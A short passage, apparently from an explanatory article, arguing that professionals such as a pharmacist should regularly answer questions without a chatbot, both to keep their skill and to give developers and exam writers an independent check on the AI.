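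The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The pharmacist could answer one question in ten before seeing the chatbot's answer. If an unaided answer takes her 20 minutes and a review takes five, this adds 30% to her working time. She keeps some of her skill, and the developer learns how often she is right on her own. The exam writers also need an independent source, such as records of which patients on warfarin bled.
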